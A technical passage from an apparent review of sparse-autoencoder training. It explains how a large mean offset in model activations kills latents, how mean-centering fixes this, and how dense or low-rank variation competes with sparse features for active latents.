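| 10 | 34% | 33% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 17% | 99% |

The last column includes the latents in the second column. By symmetry, as many latents are positive on every token as are never positive, and the third column counts the rest. At $\gamma = 20$, the sign of only about one latent in six depends on the token. As $\gamma$ grows further, the ReLU rate approaches one half and the TopK rate approaches $1 - k/n$, which is 99.2% here.

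### The planted offset

To check that the offset is the cause, Simon and colleagues built a generator with 100 random unit vectors as planted features in 50 dimensions. Exactly five features, chosen uniformly, are active in each sample. An active coefficient is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian plus 0.5. The generator then adds a constant to the first coordinate, which they varied so that $\gamma$ ranged from about 1 to 50. By default the SAE has 100 latents and $k = 5$, matching the generator.

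Without the added constant, this generator has a $\gamma$ of only about 0.2. An active coefficient averages 1.30, and its square averages 2.05. Each feature is on 5% of the time, and the sum of 100 random unit vectors has a length of about 10, so the mean activation has a norm of roughly $0.05 \times 1.30 \times 10 = 0.65$. The mean squared length of a sample is about $5 \times 2.05 = 10.2$, so $\|\sigma\|$ is about 3.1. The sparse features alone therefore produce an offset far too small to kill any latents. Reaching $\gamma = 40$ takes a constant of about 125, almost a hundred times a typical active coefficient.

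By the same estimate, $\gamma$ is also about 0.2 for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench benchmark, and reaching $\gamma = 5$ would require raising the norm of its bias from 0.5 to about 140. Rankings on the benchmark therefore don't measure how well SAE designs handle a large offset.

In the planted data, the share of dead latents at initialisation rose with every increase in $\gamma$. The ReLU formula matched the measured rates closely, and the TopK formula became accurate above $\gamma = 3$, as expected from its assumption of a nearly fixed threshold. Simon and colleagues repeated the test in 100 dimensions, with dictionaries 10 to 100 times as wide as the input and $k$ from 5 to 100. They also held the offset at 50 and changed the variation around it. The death rates followed the same curves, which is good evidence that the ratio matters and not the size of the offset alone.

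They then compared an ordinary SAE at $\gamma = 40$ with one that used mean-centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average activation before encoding and adds it back to the reconstruction. The centred SAE recovered the planted features with an MMCS of 0.97. The ordinary SAE scored 0.38, and its reconstruction error was about ten times higher. A score of 0.38 means the ordinary SAE had hardly learned the planted features. With 100 latents in 50 dimensions, random decoder directions would score about 0.35, because each planted feature would have some latent pointing somewhat toward it by chance.

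The centred SAE also serves fairly well as a purely sparse control. Subtracting the average removes the planted constant and the 0.65 that the sparse features contribute to the average, leaving almost the same data as without an offset. The planted features were clearly recoverable, and the constant alone accounts for the failure. But the test is otherwise easy, since the features are equally frequent and independent, and the SAE has the right width and L0. It doesn't show how an offset interacts with feature hierarchy or with a dictionary that is too narrow.

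### Why the bias learns slowly

The decoder bias could in principle cancel the offset during training. In the SAEs that Simon and colleagues use, the encoder receives $x - b_{dec}$, so every shift vanishes once $b_{dec}$ reaches $\mu$. On the planted data, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to $\mu$ within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% at $\gamma$ around 20 but only 50–70% at $\gamma$ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

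Dead latents that were positive on some tokens but never reached the top $k$ mostly revived within 200,000 steps, even when the experimenters froze the bias. Dead latents with negative pre-activations on every token revived only as the bias moved, and they stayed dead permanently when it was frozen.

The bias learns slowly partly because a small change to an encoder weight has its effect multiplied by the input, which is about $\|\mu\|$ on the outlier coordinate, while the same change to the bias is not multiplied. At initialisation, the measured ratio of the encoder-weight gradient to the bias gradient grew in proportion to $\|\mu\|$. Simon and colleagues also trained with SignSGD, which changes every parameter by the same amount per step. The latents still captured the offset within a few thousand steps, whatever its size. After a million steps, the bias had reached about 60% of an offset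 of norm 10 and had barely moved towards one of norm 200.

The bias also learns more slowly because, once a few live latents have learned to reconstruct $\mu$, little error remains to push the bias towards it. When the experimenters froze all the weights at $\gamma = 20$, so that only the bias could reduce the error, the bias reached 99% of $\mu$ in about 120,000 steps. In normal training it had reached only 87% after a million. The SAE therefore uses latents to represent a constant that the bias could have represented without them.

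Because of this, $\gamma$ predicts how many latents start out dead but not how long they stay dead. AlphaFold 3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but the norm of the offset is about 80,000 in AlphaFold 3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold 3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

Training for longer is not a practical fix, as a rough calculation shows. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the sweep on real models, a bias entry that has to reach 80,000 needs about 80 million steps. If the offset were split among a handful of coordinates, training would still take tens of millions of steps. After 100,000 steps, the bias had captured less than 0.3% of the mean in AlphaFold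 3, a layer of ESM3 and a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Dividing all activations by one constant would shorten this distance but leave $\gamma$ and the initial death rate unchanged. The single outlier coordinate in the planted test is probably a hard case for recovery, because an offset of the same norm spread evenly over 50 coordinates would require each bias entry to move only a seventh as far.

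### What the auxiliary loss can repair

Many TopK SAEs include a loss term called AuxK, introduced in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so those with negative pre-activations receive no gradient from it. It also barely changed how fast the bias moved towards $\mu$ in the planted test.

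AuxK still reduces the number of latents that are negative on every token, because some of them die during training. The latents aligned with $\mu$ first grow to large values to reconstruct it, which raises the value needed to reach the top $k$. When their values fall, this threshold drops and excluded latents can fire. But the same downward pressure pushes other latents below zero. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset half of the revivals, and at 30 or more they offset nearly all of them. The total number of dead latents then looks flat even though individual latents are dying and reviving.

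AuxK gives a gradient to latents that are positive but excluded, which helps keep them from falling below zero. It prevented most of these deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but not at 30. By a $\gamma$ of 30, most of the lasting damage also comes from latents that were negative from the start, which get no gradient from AuxK.

The results at $\gamma = 40$ are more mixed than this account suggests. In one experiment, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to that of the centred SAE after about 800,000 steps. In a sweep over two orders of magnitude of learning rate at the same $\gamma$, more than 84% of latents remained dead with AuxK at every rate except the highest. AuxK can therefore work with a large offset under some settings, but not reliably. Mean-centering kept dead latents below 6% and MMCS at 0.98 or higher at every learning rate in the sweep.

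### Starting the bias in the right place

Mean-centering needs no extra computation once training begins. If $b_{dec}$ starts at $\mu$ instead of zero, the pre-activation is $w \cdot (x - \mu)$ from the first step, and the bias needs to change only a little during training.

Massive activations on a few tokens can pull the ordinary average far from the typical token, and subtracting it then adds a new constant offset to every ordinary token. Simon and colleagues avoid this by using the geometric median as the starting point instead. This is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and a few extreme tokens can hardly move it. In 15 of their 19 models, the choice between average and median made no real difference. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language encoder, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centering, 89% with the ordinary average, and none with the geometric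 median.

Papers differ in how they initialise the decoder bias, $b_{dec}$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* starts it at the geometric median. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, subtracts $b_{dec}$ from the input during training but starts it at zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also starts it at zero, on raw activations from Pythia-70M. That probably does little harm, since Simon and colleagues found only 3.6% of latents dead at initialisation in a neighbouring layer of the same model. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts both biases at zero, which is riskier with vision models because several of them have large offsets.

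If an SAE feeds $x$ to the encoder without subtracting $b_{dec}$, the decoder bias does not affect the pre-activations, so even a perfect $b_{dec}$ would not revive a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token. The latent's own weights and encoder bias receive no gradient either, so it stays dead unless the loss includes a term that trains inactive latents.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described an SAE of this kind, with a ReLU, both biases starting at zero and no method for reviving latents. After training, less than 1% of its latents were dead, meaning they had not fired in 10 million samples. For that many samples $C$ is about 5.2, and the ReLU formula gives a death rate below 1% only if $\gamma$ is less than about 2.2. So if the signals were roughly Gaussian, the offsets in those language models must have been modest.

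Anthropic's later recipe, described by Conerly and colleagues in *Circuits Updates* (2025), handles the offset in the encoder. It uses a sample of the data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires at a chosen rate. The offset shifts a latent's pre-activations by a constant, $w \cdot \mu$, so a bias set this way cancels this shift. The recipe also adds a small penalty that gives inactive latents a gradient, including those with negative pre-activations, which get none from AuxK. Conerly and colleagues think both steps help reduce dead latents, though they did not test each decision separately. The decoder bias still starts at zero, so the SAE has to learn to output $\mu$, and the live latents may well learn it before the bias does.

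### Large and small offsets in real models

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on newly initialised SAEs for 454 layers from 19 models, without fitting any parameters to the data. The Spearman correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was strong, at 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU. This means $\gamma$ puts the layers in roughly the right order, but because Spearman correlation compares only rank order, it does not show that the predicted percentage is right for each layer.

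Part of the scatter arises because token activations in some models differ greatly in norm. This variation inflates $\|\sigma\|$ without changing which latents reach the top $k$ on any token. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token's activation before measuring $\gamma$, though they train the SAEs on the original activations. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalising raised $\gamma$ by a factor of 5.3 in the median layer. Without it, the correlation within that model had the wrong sign, at −0.61.

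The formula also assumes Gaussian signals. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, instead of the 4.3 expected for a Gaussian, so some tokens activated latents that the formula counts as dead. Layers with such heavy tails had 5–9% fewer dead latents than predicted.

Centering greatly reduced the share of dead latents where the offset was large. At initialisation, without AuxK, it cut the share from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3. In layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, roughly 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and 25% with AuxK. With centering, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

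The revived latents also turned out to be useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts, such as annotated structures in proteins, had at least one latent that detected them with an F1 above 0.7:

| Latents in the SAE | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than an ordinary one four times as wide. The researchers picked the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because earlier SAEs on a related protein model could detect them, so the totals are a poor measure of how well the SAEs cover biology in general, but the comparison between the columns is fair. Removing the offset helped more than only reducing the number of dead latents. Normalising each token to a fixed length cut the share of dead latents in the same layer to about 20%,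 but that SAE captured fewer concepts than the ordinary one.

Centering also helps SAEs with other nonlinearities. With JumpReLU, it reduced dead latents from 63% to zero on the vision model DINOv2-L. It also eliminated dead latents on AlphaFold 3, but L0 rose above 640 against a target of 64, so the SAE was no longer sparse. Centering does not prevent latents from dying for other reasons later in training. A strong enough L1 penalty killed about 80% of the latents in a centered ReLU SAE that had started with none dead.

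GPT-2 and Pythia gain little from centering. At the middle layers used for training, their $\gamma$ is low, and their SAEs had almost no dead latents even without centering. Some of their other layers have a noticeable offset, and in layer 11 of GPT-2 a third of latents were dead at initialisation without centering. But the bias can learn a modest offset within an ordinary training run, and Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

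That result may not extend to all language models. Their suite contained GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of ModernBERT, but none of the large models that researchers now study most. In the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the growing offset that Cao and colleagues measured was already visible after 10,000 training steps. But $\gamma$ reaches 5 only when their ratio $R$ reaches 0.98, where the offset makes up 96% of the mean squared length of the activations. An offset can therefore look dominant in a study of low-precision training and still be too small to cause severe ReLU death. Researchers can measure $\gamma$ in one pass over a batch of activations, so they don't need to guess it from the type of model.

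### Why a constant is the easiest dense component to remove

$b_{dec}$ can represent $\mu$ without using any latents, so the only difficulty is getting it to the right value, which the experimenter can do before training starts.

The estimate doesn't need much data either. The average of $M$ independent tokens differs from the true mean by about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{M}$, so centering on it leaves a $\gamma$ of about $1/\sqrt{M}$, however large the original offset was. With 500 tokens, the number Simon and colleagues use for the geometric median, $\gamma$ is about 0.04.

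None of this works for the varying term $Ut$, because it averages to zero and subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean from all their activations before training, and a single varying direction still accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of their ten models. Some latents can also stay dead after centering when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, as in the genomic model Evo1.

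## How a sparse code represents a dense subspace, and what that costs

After centering, the dense term that remains in the generator is $Ut$, which an SAE can reconstruct only with its latents. No published planted test appears to include such a term and measure how well an SAE recovers the sparse features in its presence, so its effects have to be calculated from the generator. Calculations without a named source are original to this report and treat the $r$ entries of $t$ as independent Gaussians with equal variance.

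### Two opposite latents for one signed direction

Start with $r = 1$. The dense term is then $tu$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $t$ is positive on some tokens and negative on others. A latent's value is never negative, so a latent with decoder direction $u$ can add $u$ to the reconstruction but can't subtract it. Two latents pointing in opposite directions solve this, because

$$t = \text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t).$$

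Two latents form an antipodal pair, with one representing the positive values along $u$ and the other the negative values along $-u$. At most one of them is active on any token.

The alternative is a single latent that is nearly always active. Its value is $\text{ReLU}(t + c)$ for some constant $c$, and the decoder bias contains $-cu$ to cancel the constant. If $t$ has a variance of 1, the two arrangements compare as follows:

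| Arrangement | Average L1 | Variance of $t$ lost | Tokens with an active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 0.80 | 0% | 100% |
| Single latent, $c = 3$ | 3.00 | 0.02% | 99.9% |
| Single latent, $c = 2$ | 2.01 | 0.6% | 98% |
| Single latent, $c = 1$ | 1.08 | 7.5% | 84% |

The pair has a lower L1 penalty than the single latent because the single latent's activation includes the constant $c$ on almost every token. Lowering $c$ reduces the single latent's penalty but cuts off more of the negative values. At $c = 1$, the single latent already loses 7.5% of the variance, and its penalty is still higher than the pair's.

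Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves more generally that, for a single number with any distribution, the best code under an L1 penalty needs at most two latents, and that if it needs two, their decoder directions are opposite. When the penalty is small, the total L1 norm of the code is about the average distance between the data and the bias, which is smallest when the bias is the median. The data on each side of the median then need their own latent. But if the number is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median is that minimum, so no data lie below it and one latent is enough. Dorrell checked this by fitting ten nonnegative units to a single number. Only two of them had nonzero values, and these matched the predicted form.

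The same boundary applies to planted features. A feature that is off more than half the time gets one latent. This includes every feature in SynthSAEBench, where the most frequent one is on in only 40% of samples. A Gaussian $t$ is symmetric about its median, so it always needs a pair of latents.

The L1 argument does not carry over directly to TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, where sparsity depends only on the number of active latents. Without a threshold, a pair and a single latent both use about one active latent per token. With one, the pair can be inactive when $t$ is near zero, where Gaussian values are most common and omitting them adds little reconstruction error. A single latent can be inactive only at the far negative end, where there are few tokens. Sun and colleagues found antipodal pairs among the dense latents of SAEs trained on real models.

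If each member of the pair fires only when its value exceeds 0.5, each fires on about 31% of tokens, and neither fires on the remaining 38%. Both count as dense latents under the usual 10% cutoff. If active latents keep their full values, as in a JumpReLU SAE, the reconstruction loses only 3% of the variance, all of it on tokens where neither latent fires. An L1 penalty strong enough to produce the same threshold raises the loss to 19%, because it also shrinks every active value by 0.5.

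### One active latent per dimension

An SAE can represent a subspace of rank $r$ with $r$ antipodal pairs of latents ($2r$ in total), with one member of each pair active on a typical token. A smaller dictionary can also work. In two dimensions, for example, nonnegative combinations of three directions 120° apart can reach every point. But this still takes two active latents per token, and the average L1 penalty is 30% higher than with two perpendicular pairs.

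Using fewer than $r$ active latents is much harder. Any set of $r - 1$ latents can represent only a lower-dimensional slice of the subspace, so the SAE would need very many latents to have a suitable set for every token. Using fewer active latents can work when the signal stays on a curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows SAEs covering a circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents, each firing on its own arc, and warns that such tiling may take up latents that could have represented rarer features.

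Tiling a Gaussian cloud in many dimensions takes too many latents. Suppose every token in 24 dimensions must have a latent whose cosine similarity with its dense part is at least 0.9. The dictionary would need about two billion latents, compared with 48 for a set of pairs, and up to 19% of the dense part's squared length could still be unexplained.

The directions of the pairs are arbitrary in this setting. A Gaussian with equal variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation, so pairs along any set of perpendicular axes reconstruct it equally well. An SAE can therefore recover the dense subspace but not the particular columns of $U$, and a one-to-one score such as MCC would wrongly count this as a failure. In their test of crowded sparse features, Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that the individual latents were unstable, but the subspace they spanned was much more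 similar across training runs than chance would predict. This pattern held for several subspace ranks and sparsity levels.

Representing a dense subspace requires many more active latents but uses little of the dictionary. Adding a dense subspace with $r = 24$ to SynthSAEBench raises the number of active latents needed from 34 to about 58, or to 49 if the pair of latents for each coordinate is inactive when that coordinate is within half a standard deviation of zero. The 48 extra latents take up about 1% of a dictionary of 4,096.

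An SAE of that width is too narrow to represent all the planted features, so it needs somewhat fewer active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of about 25 worked well for most of their SAE designs. Adding 24 dense directions would raise the equivalent L0 to about 49, nearly double.

### What an SAE drops when the L0 is held fixed

If the L0 stays at 34, the SAE has to leave out some latents. We assume for now that it has learned the right dictionary and its directions are roughly perpendicular. Leaving out a latent with value $v$ then adds $v^2$ to the squared error, so the error is smallest when the SAE keeps the 34 largest values on each token. A TopK SAE does this by construction.

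Which values are largest depends on how much variance the dense subspace holds. In SynthSAEBench, the sparse features contribute a total variance of about 780, and a typical active coefficient is about 4.5. With 24 dense directions sharing their variance equally, a dense coordinate displaces a sparse latent roughly when its magnitude exceeds 4.5:

| Share of total variance in $Ut$ | Standard deviation per dense direction | Sparse latents displaced, out of 34 | Dense variance kept |
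|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.4 | 13% |
| 30% | 3.7 | 5 | 69% |
| 50% | 5.7 | 10 | 89% |
| 90% | 17.1 | 19 | 99.5% |

A weak dense subspace mostly ends up in the reconstruction error and has little effect on the sparse features. A strong one takes up more than half of the code's active latents, displacing the sparse latents with the smallest coefficients first. In SynthSAEBench, these tend to belong to rare features, which have slightly lower mean coefficients.

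An SAE with a fixed sparsity penalty can increase its L0 to accommodate dense latents. If each active latent adds a fixed amount to the penalty, a sparse latent can still lower the total loss however many dense latents are active. Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty, an unused latent can lower the loss whenever the norm of the reconstruction error on any single token exceeds the amount by which the penalty shrinks active values. The SAE will therefore probably represent a strong dense direction while the dictionary has room. But experimenters usually adjust the penalty to reach a chosen L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an automatic controller for this, which would respond to dense latents by raising the penalty until other latents stopped firing.

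In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues add a small linear path beside the SAE so that the dense part need not use any latents, which avoids the competition for them.

### Gaussian variation under an L1 penalty

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a closely related case. They model an activation from a passage of reasoning as

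$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction and $g$ is Gaussian variation spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions. The fixed direction stands for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and the Gaussian part stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The average squared length of $g$ is 1, so $b^2$ is the total variance however many directions share it.

They assume a perfect dictionary with one perpendicular direction for each dimension and ask what an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ does to the code. The penalty shrinks every value by $\lambda/2$, as it does for a single latent, and removes any value smaller than that. Each Gaussian coordinate has a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so the cutoff measured in standard deviations is

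$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the Gaussian part of the code is at most

$$b^2 \, \frac{2\phi(u)}{u},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. This falls exponentially as $k - 1$ grows. The fixed cue is easier to keep, since all of its size lies along one direction and the penalty reduces it only once.

The code loses more of the Gaussian part when the same total variance is spread over more directions. If the penalty is set so that the cutoff is half a standard deviation when one direction holds all the variance, the code keeps 42% of the Gaussian part's squared length. With the same penalty and total variance, it keeps 15% when the variance is split equally across four directions, 1.2% across 16, and 0.04% across 36.

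The result depends on the total variance staying fixed. If each new direction adds its own variance, $b$ grows with $\sqrt{k-1}$, the cutoff $u$ does not change, and the code keeps the same share of every direction. So an L1 penalty suppresses variance that is spread thinly across directions, and high dimension is a problem only when it reduces the variance per direction. This matches the first row of the table above, where a TopK limit leaves most of a weak dense subspace in the error. Ma and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for TopK.

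They wanted to explain why SAE latents that seem to track reasoning may respond only to associated words. Across 22 configurations, inserting a few such words into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents. They did not test the Gaussian model by training SAEs on it. Their idealised code can also take negative values, so it needs no antipodal pairs. The theorem therefore explains what a sparsity penalty does to a known dense subspace, but not which latents an SAE would learn from one.

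### Leakage into sparse latents

A dense subspace also affects the latents for sparse features, even when the SAE has enough active latents to represent both the subspace and the features. Planted directions are usually random, so they overlap slightly with the dense subspace. On average, a random unit vector in $D$ dimensions has a fraction $r/D$ of its squared length in a subspace of rank $r$. For a subspace of rank 24 in 768 dimensions, this is 3.1%.

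Suppose the latent for feature $i$ uses the planted direction $d_i$ as its encoder direction. Ignoring the constant offset, its pre-activation is

$$d_i \cdot x = c_i + d_i \cdot Ut + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j \, (d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The second term is leakage from the dense subspace. The leakage has a variance of about $V/D$, where $V$ is the total variance of $Ut$. The rank cancels out because a low-rank subspace overlaps less with $d_i$ but has more variance in each direction.

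The last term is interference from the other sparse features, which is present even without a dense component. In SynthSAEBench its standard deviation is about 1. A dense subspace with half of the total variance adds leakage of the same size, and one with 90% adds leakage with a standard deviation of 3.

Leakage of this size can ruin a latent as a detector. Suppose a latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds 3, and its feature's coefficient is about 4.5. It fires wrongly on about 0.15% of tokens if the only interference is sparse and treated as Gaussian. The rate rises to 1.8% if the dense subspace holds half of the variance, and to 17% if it holds 90%. The average planted feature is present on only 0.2% of tokens, so most of the latent's firings would be false in both dense cases. The misfiring word latents that Chughtai and Lau found in GPT-2 Small were a real example of such leakage.

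A linear encoder can remove the leakage almost for free. Instead of $d_i$, it can use

$$w_i = \frac{(I - UU^\top)\, d_i}{1 - \|U^\top d_i\|^2}.$$

The numerator removes the part of $d_i$ that lies in the dense subspace, so $w_i \cdot Ut = 0$. The denominator restores the response to the feature itself, so $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. The vector $w_i$ is slightly longer than $d_i$, which increases the interference from other sparse features by about 1.6%.

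The decoder needs a similar correction. If the pairs reconstruct everything in the dense subspace, they also reconstruct the small part of each sparse feature that lies there. A sparse latent that outputs the whole of $d_i$ would then add this part a second time. The SAE can avoid this by removing it from the latent's decoder direction, which then has a cosine of about 0.98 with the planted direction. An SAE could therefore handle both signals correctly and still have an MCC slightly below 1.

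So recovery is possible in principle, provided that the sparse features are linearly readable. The best evidence that they are comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's logistic regressions on SynthSAEBench, which detected features nearly perfectly. Their data had no dense subspace, but removing 24 dimensions leaves 744 of the original 768, which makes the sparse features only slightly more crowded. Unlike the regressions, an SAE has no labels. It has to find both the subspace and the features from the activations alone, and this calculation doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

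### Mixing when the L0 is too low

If an SAE's L0 is too low, its latents may also stop representing single features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each on in 40% of samples, so the correct L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. This component was negative when the features were negatively correlated.

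Squared error rewards this mixing. Suppose that features $i$ and $j$ are both present but only latent $i$ can be active. With the correct dictionary, the missing feature adds $c_j^2$ to the error. If latent $i$'s decoder tilts slightly towards $d_j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, that error becomes

$$(c_j - \varepsilon c_i)^2 \approx c_j^2 - 2\varepsilon c_i c_j.$$

The tilt increases the error elsewhere, but only by order $\varepsilon^2$. *Sparse but Wrong* turns this into a theorem for SAEs without biases: if some sample has more active features than the number of latents the SAE can use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from it.

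A larger test used 50 features, 100 dimensions and a correct L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the correct dictionary, even though mixing affected every trained latent. SAEs whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 during training still ended with many wrong latents, whereas those whose L0 was lowered from 20 recovered the features.

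Every planted feature in these experiments was sparse. The appendix assumes that a dense or frequent feature has become part of several latents, and proves only that the latents' decoder directions then overlap more. Extending the result to $Ut$ is therefore an inference, and the first step of the argument does not apply to $Ut$.

If the missing component is a dense coordinate $t$, a tilt reduces the error by $2\varepsilon$ times the average of $c_i t$ over tokens where latent $i$ fires and $t$ is left out. Sparse coefficients are never negative, so $c_i c_j$ is positive whenever both features are present. But $t$ is negative as often as positive, so if it is independent of feature $i$, the average is zero and a small tilt does not reduce the error.

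The experiments support this distinction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw no mixing when the planted features were uncorrelated, even though their theorem requires only that features sometimes occur together. This is probably because a trained SAE has a decoder bias, which can represent the average amount of the missing feature. The tilt then helps only if, when latent $i$ fires, the missing amount differs from its average. For a mean-zero $t$, the average is already zero, so no bias is needed to represent it.

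Mixing with a dense subspace could still arise in other ways, for example because real dense signals are often correlated with sparse features, as position is with words that tend to open a document. Dorrell's analysis of reconstruction errors supports this. A missing signal can stay in the error without disturbing a latent if it varies over its full range while that latent is off, but it may disturb the latent if its range depends on whether the latent is on.

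Leakage can also create the correlation. A latent whose encoder still overlaps with the dense subspace is more likely to fire when $t$ points along that overlap. On the tokens where it fires, $t$ no longer averages to zero, so minimizing squared error moves the decoder further into the dense subspace. This could happen in planted data even if the generator draws $t$ independently of everything else.

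Finally, a large enough dense coordinate can take over a latent without any correlation. If $t$ is independent and no other latent represents it, a tilt changes the error by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$, and lowers it if the average of $t^2$ exceeds the average of $c_i^2$ on the tokens where latent $i$ fires. Early in training, before the SAE has learned its pairs, a strong dense direction could meet this condition for many latents at once. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of this happens.

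*Sparse but Wrong* estimates that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200–250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, representing a dense subspace of rank 24 would use roughly a quarter of the active latents, or about 15% if both latents in each pair were inactive when their coordinate was near zero.

### Planted tests that come close

Several synthetic experiments meet some of the requirements for a test of $Ut$. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plants 256 features in 768 dimensions, each occupying a subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. Its proposed SAE selects latents in groups, and it used an average of 1.2 groups of 16 latents to capture a 16-dimensional feature, where one is ideal. This is good evidence that one group can learn a whole subspace. But only four features are active in each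 sample, so any given feature is absent from about 98% of samples. The SAE can learn the other features from those samples. It could not do this with $Ut$, which is present in every sample.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varies the sparsity of the planted features and finds that SAEs generally fail to recover all of them unless the features are extremely sparse. This suggests that an SAE is unlikely to fully recover a signal present on every token, but the experiment did not test a dense subspace added to features that stayed sparse.

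*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a quantity labeled $\text{Dense}(x)$ in its synthetic tests. The tests check whether a method can divide an SAE's reconstruction error into parts, including a dense part and a part that the SAE itself introduces. The method worked as expected on synthetic vectors built from SAE latents, but less well on sparse sums of random vectors. The tests don't show how a dense subspace changes the sparse directions that an SAE learns, because they concern the makeup of the error.

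## Variance concentrated in a few directions

A latent can start out dead even when the mean is zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires on a token only when it ranks among the $k$ largest, and most latents never fire if nearly all the variance lies in a few directions.

### Why most latents never reach the top k

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the centred activations. Its unit eigenvectors $e_j$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one of them. A latent with encoder direction $w$ has a pre-activation with variance

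$$w^\top \Sigma w = \sum_j \lambda_j (w \cdot e_j)^2.$$

If the eigenvalues are all equal, the variance is the same along every unit-length $w$. If a few are much larger than the rest, the variance depends almost entirely on how much $w$ overlaps with those few components. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along any one component, and some latents have far less than others.

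Suppose the activations vary along a single direction. For a given input, each latent's pre-activation is then its overlap with that direction multiplied by a number shared by all latents. When that number is positive, the $k$ latents with the most positive overlaps fire, and when it is negative, the $k$ with the most negative overlaps fire. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, only 128 ever fire and the other 98% are dead.

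The same reasoning extends to $r$ directions. On any token, the pre-activations are roughly Gaussian across latents, and a latent must be $t_k = 2.42$ standard deviations above zero to reach the top 64. Its best chance comes on tokens that point the same way as its own projection onto the $r$-dimensional subspace. There, its pre-activation in standard deviations equals the length of that projection, scaled so that each coordinate has a variance of 1 across latents. The squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, so

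$$P(\text{dead}) \approx P(\chi^2_r < t_k^2).$$

| Directions that vary | Latents dead at initialisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 1% |

This assumes enough tokens to cover every direction in the subspace. With 100,000 tokens, the figure for 16 directions would be closer to 6%. In both cases, latents die this way only when the subspace has very few directions.

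Simon and colleagues found that 4 of the 4,096 principal components in a middle layer of the genomic model Evo1 hold 99% of the variance. Centering the activations reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%. Every latent that remained dead was positive on some tokens but never ranked in the top 64. The estimated dead share for four directions is 79%, which is close to the measured 73% given how crude the estimate is. About 58% of latents were still dead after training.

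The live latents in Evo1 had a median pre-activation variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones, but variance alone did not determine which latents survived. A latent that follows the same signal as a stronger one peaks on the same tokens and never exceeds it. Some low-variance latents survived because they peaked on tokens where the dominant latents had moderate values.

### Measuring concentration with effective rank

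The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction with any variance at all, so it is nearly always full for real activations. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, takes the sizes into account. If the matrix of centred activations has singular values $s_1, \dots, s_D$, then

$$p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Some researchers use the covariance eigenvalues instead, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. This gives the strongest directions more weight. Two spectra in 100 dimensions show how much the choice matters:

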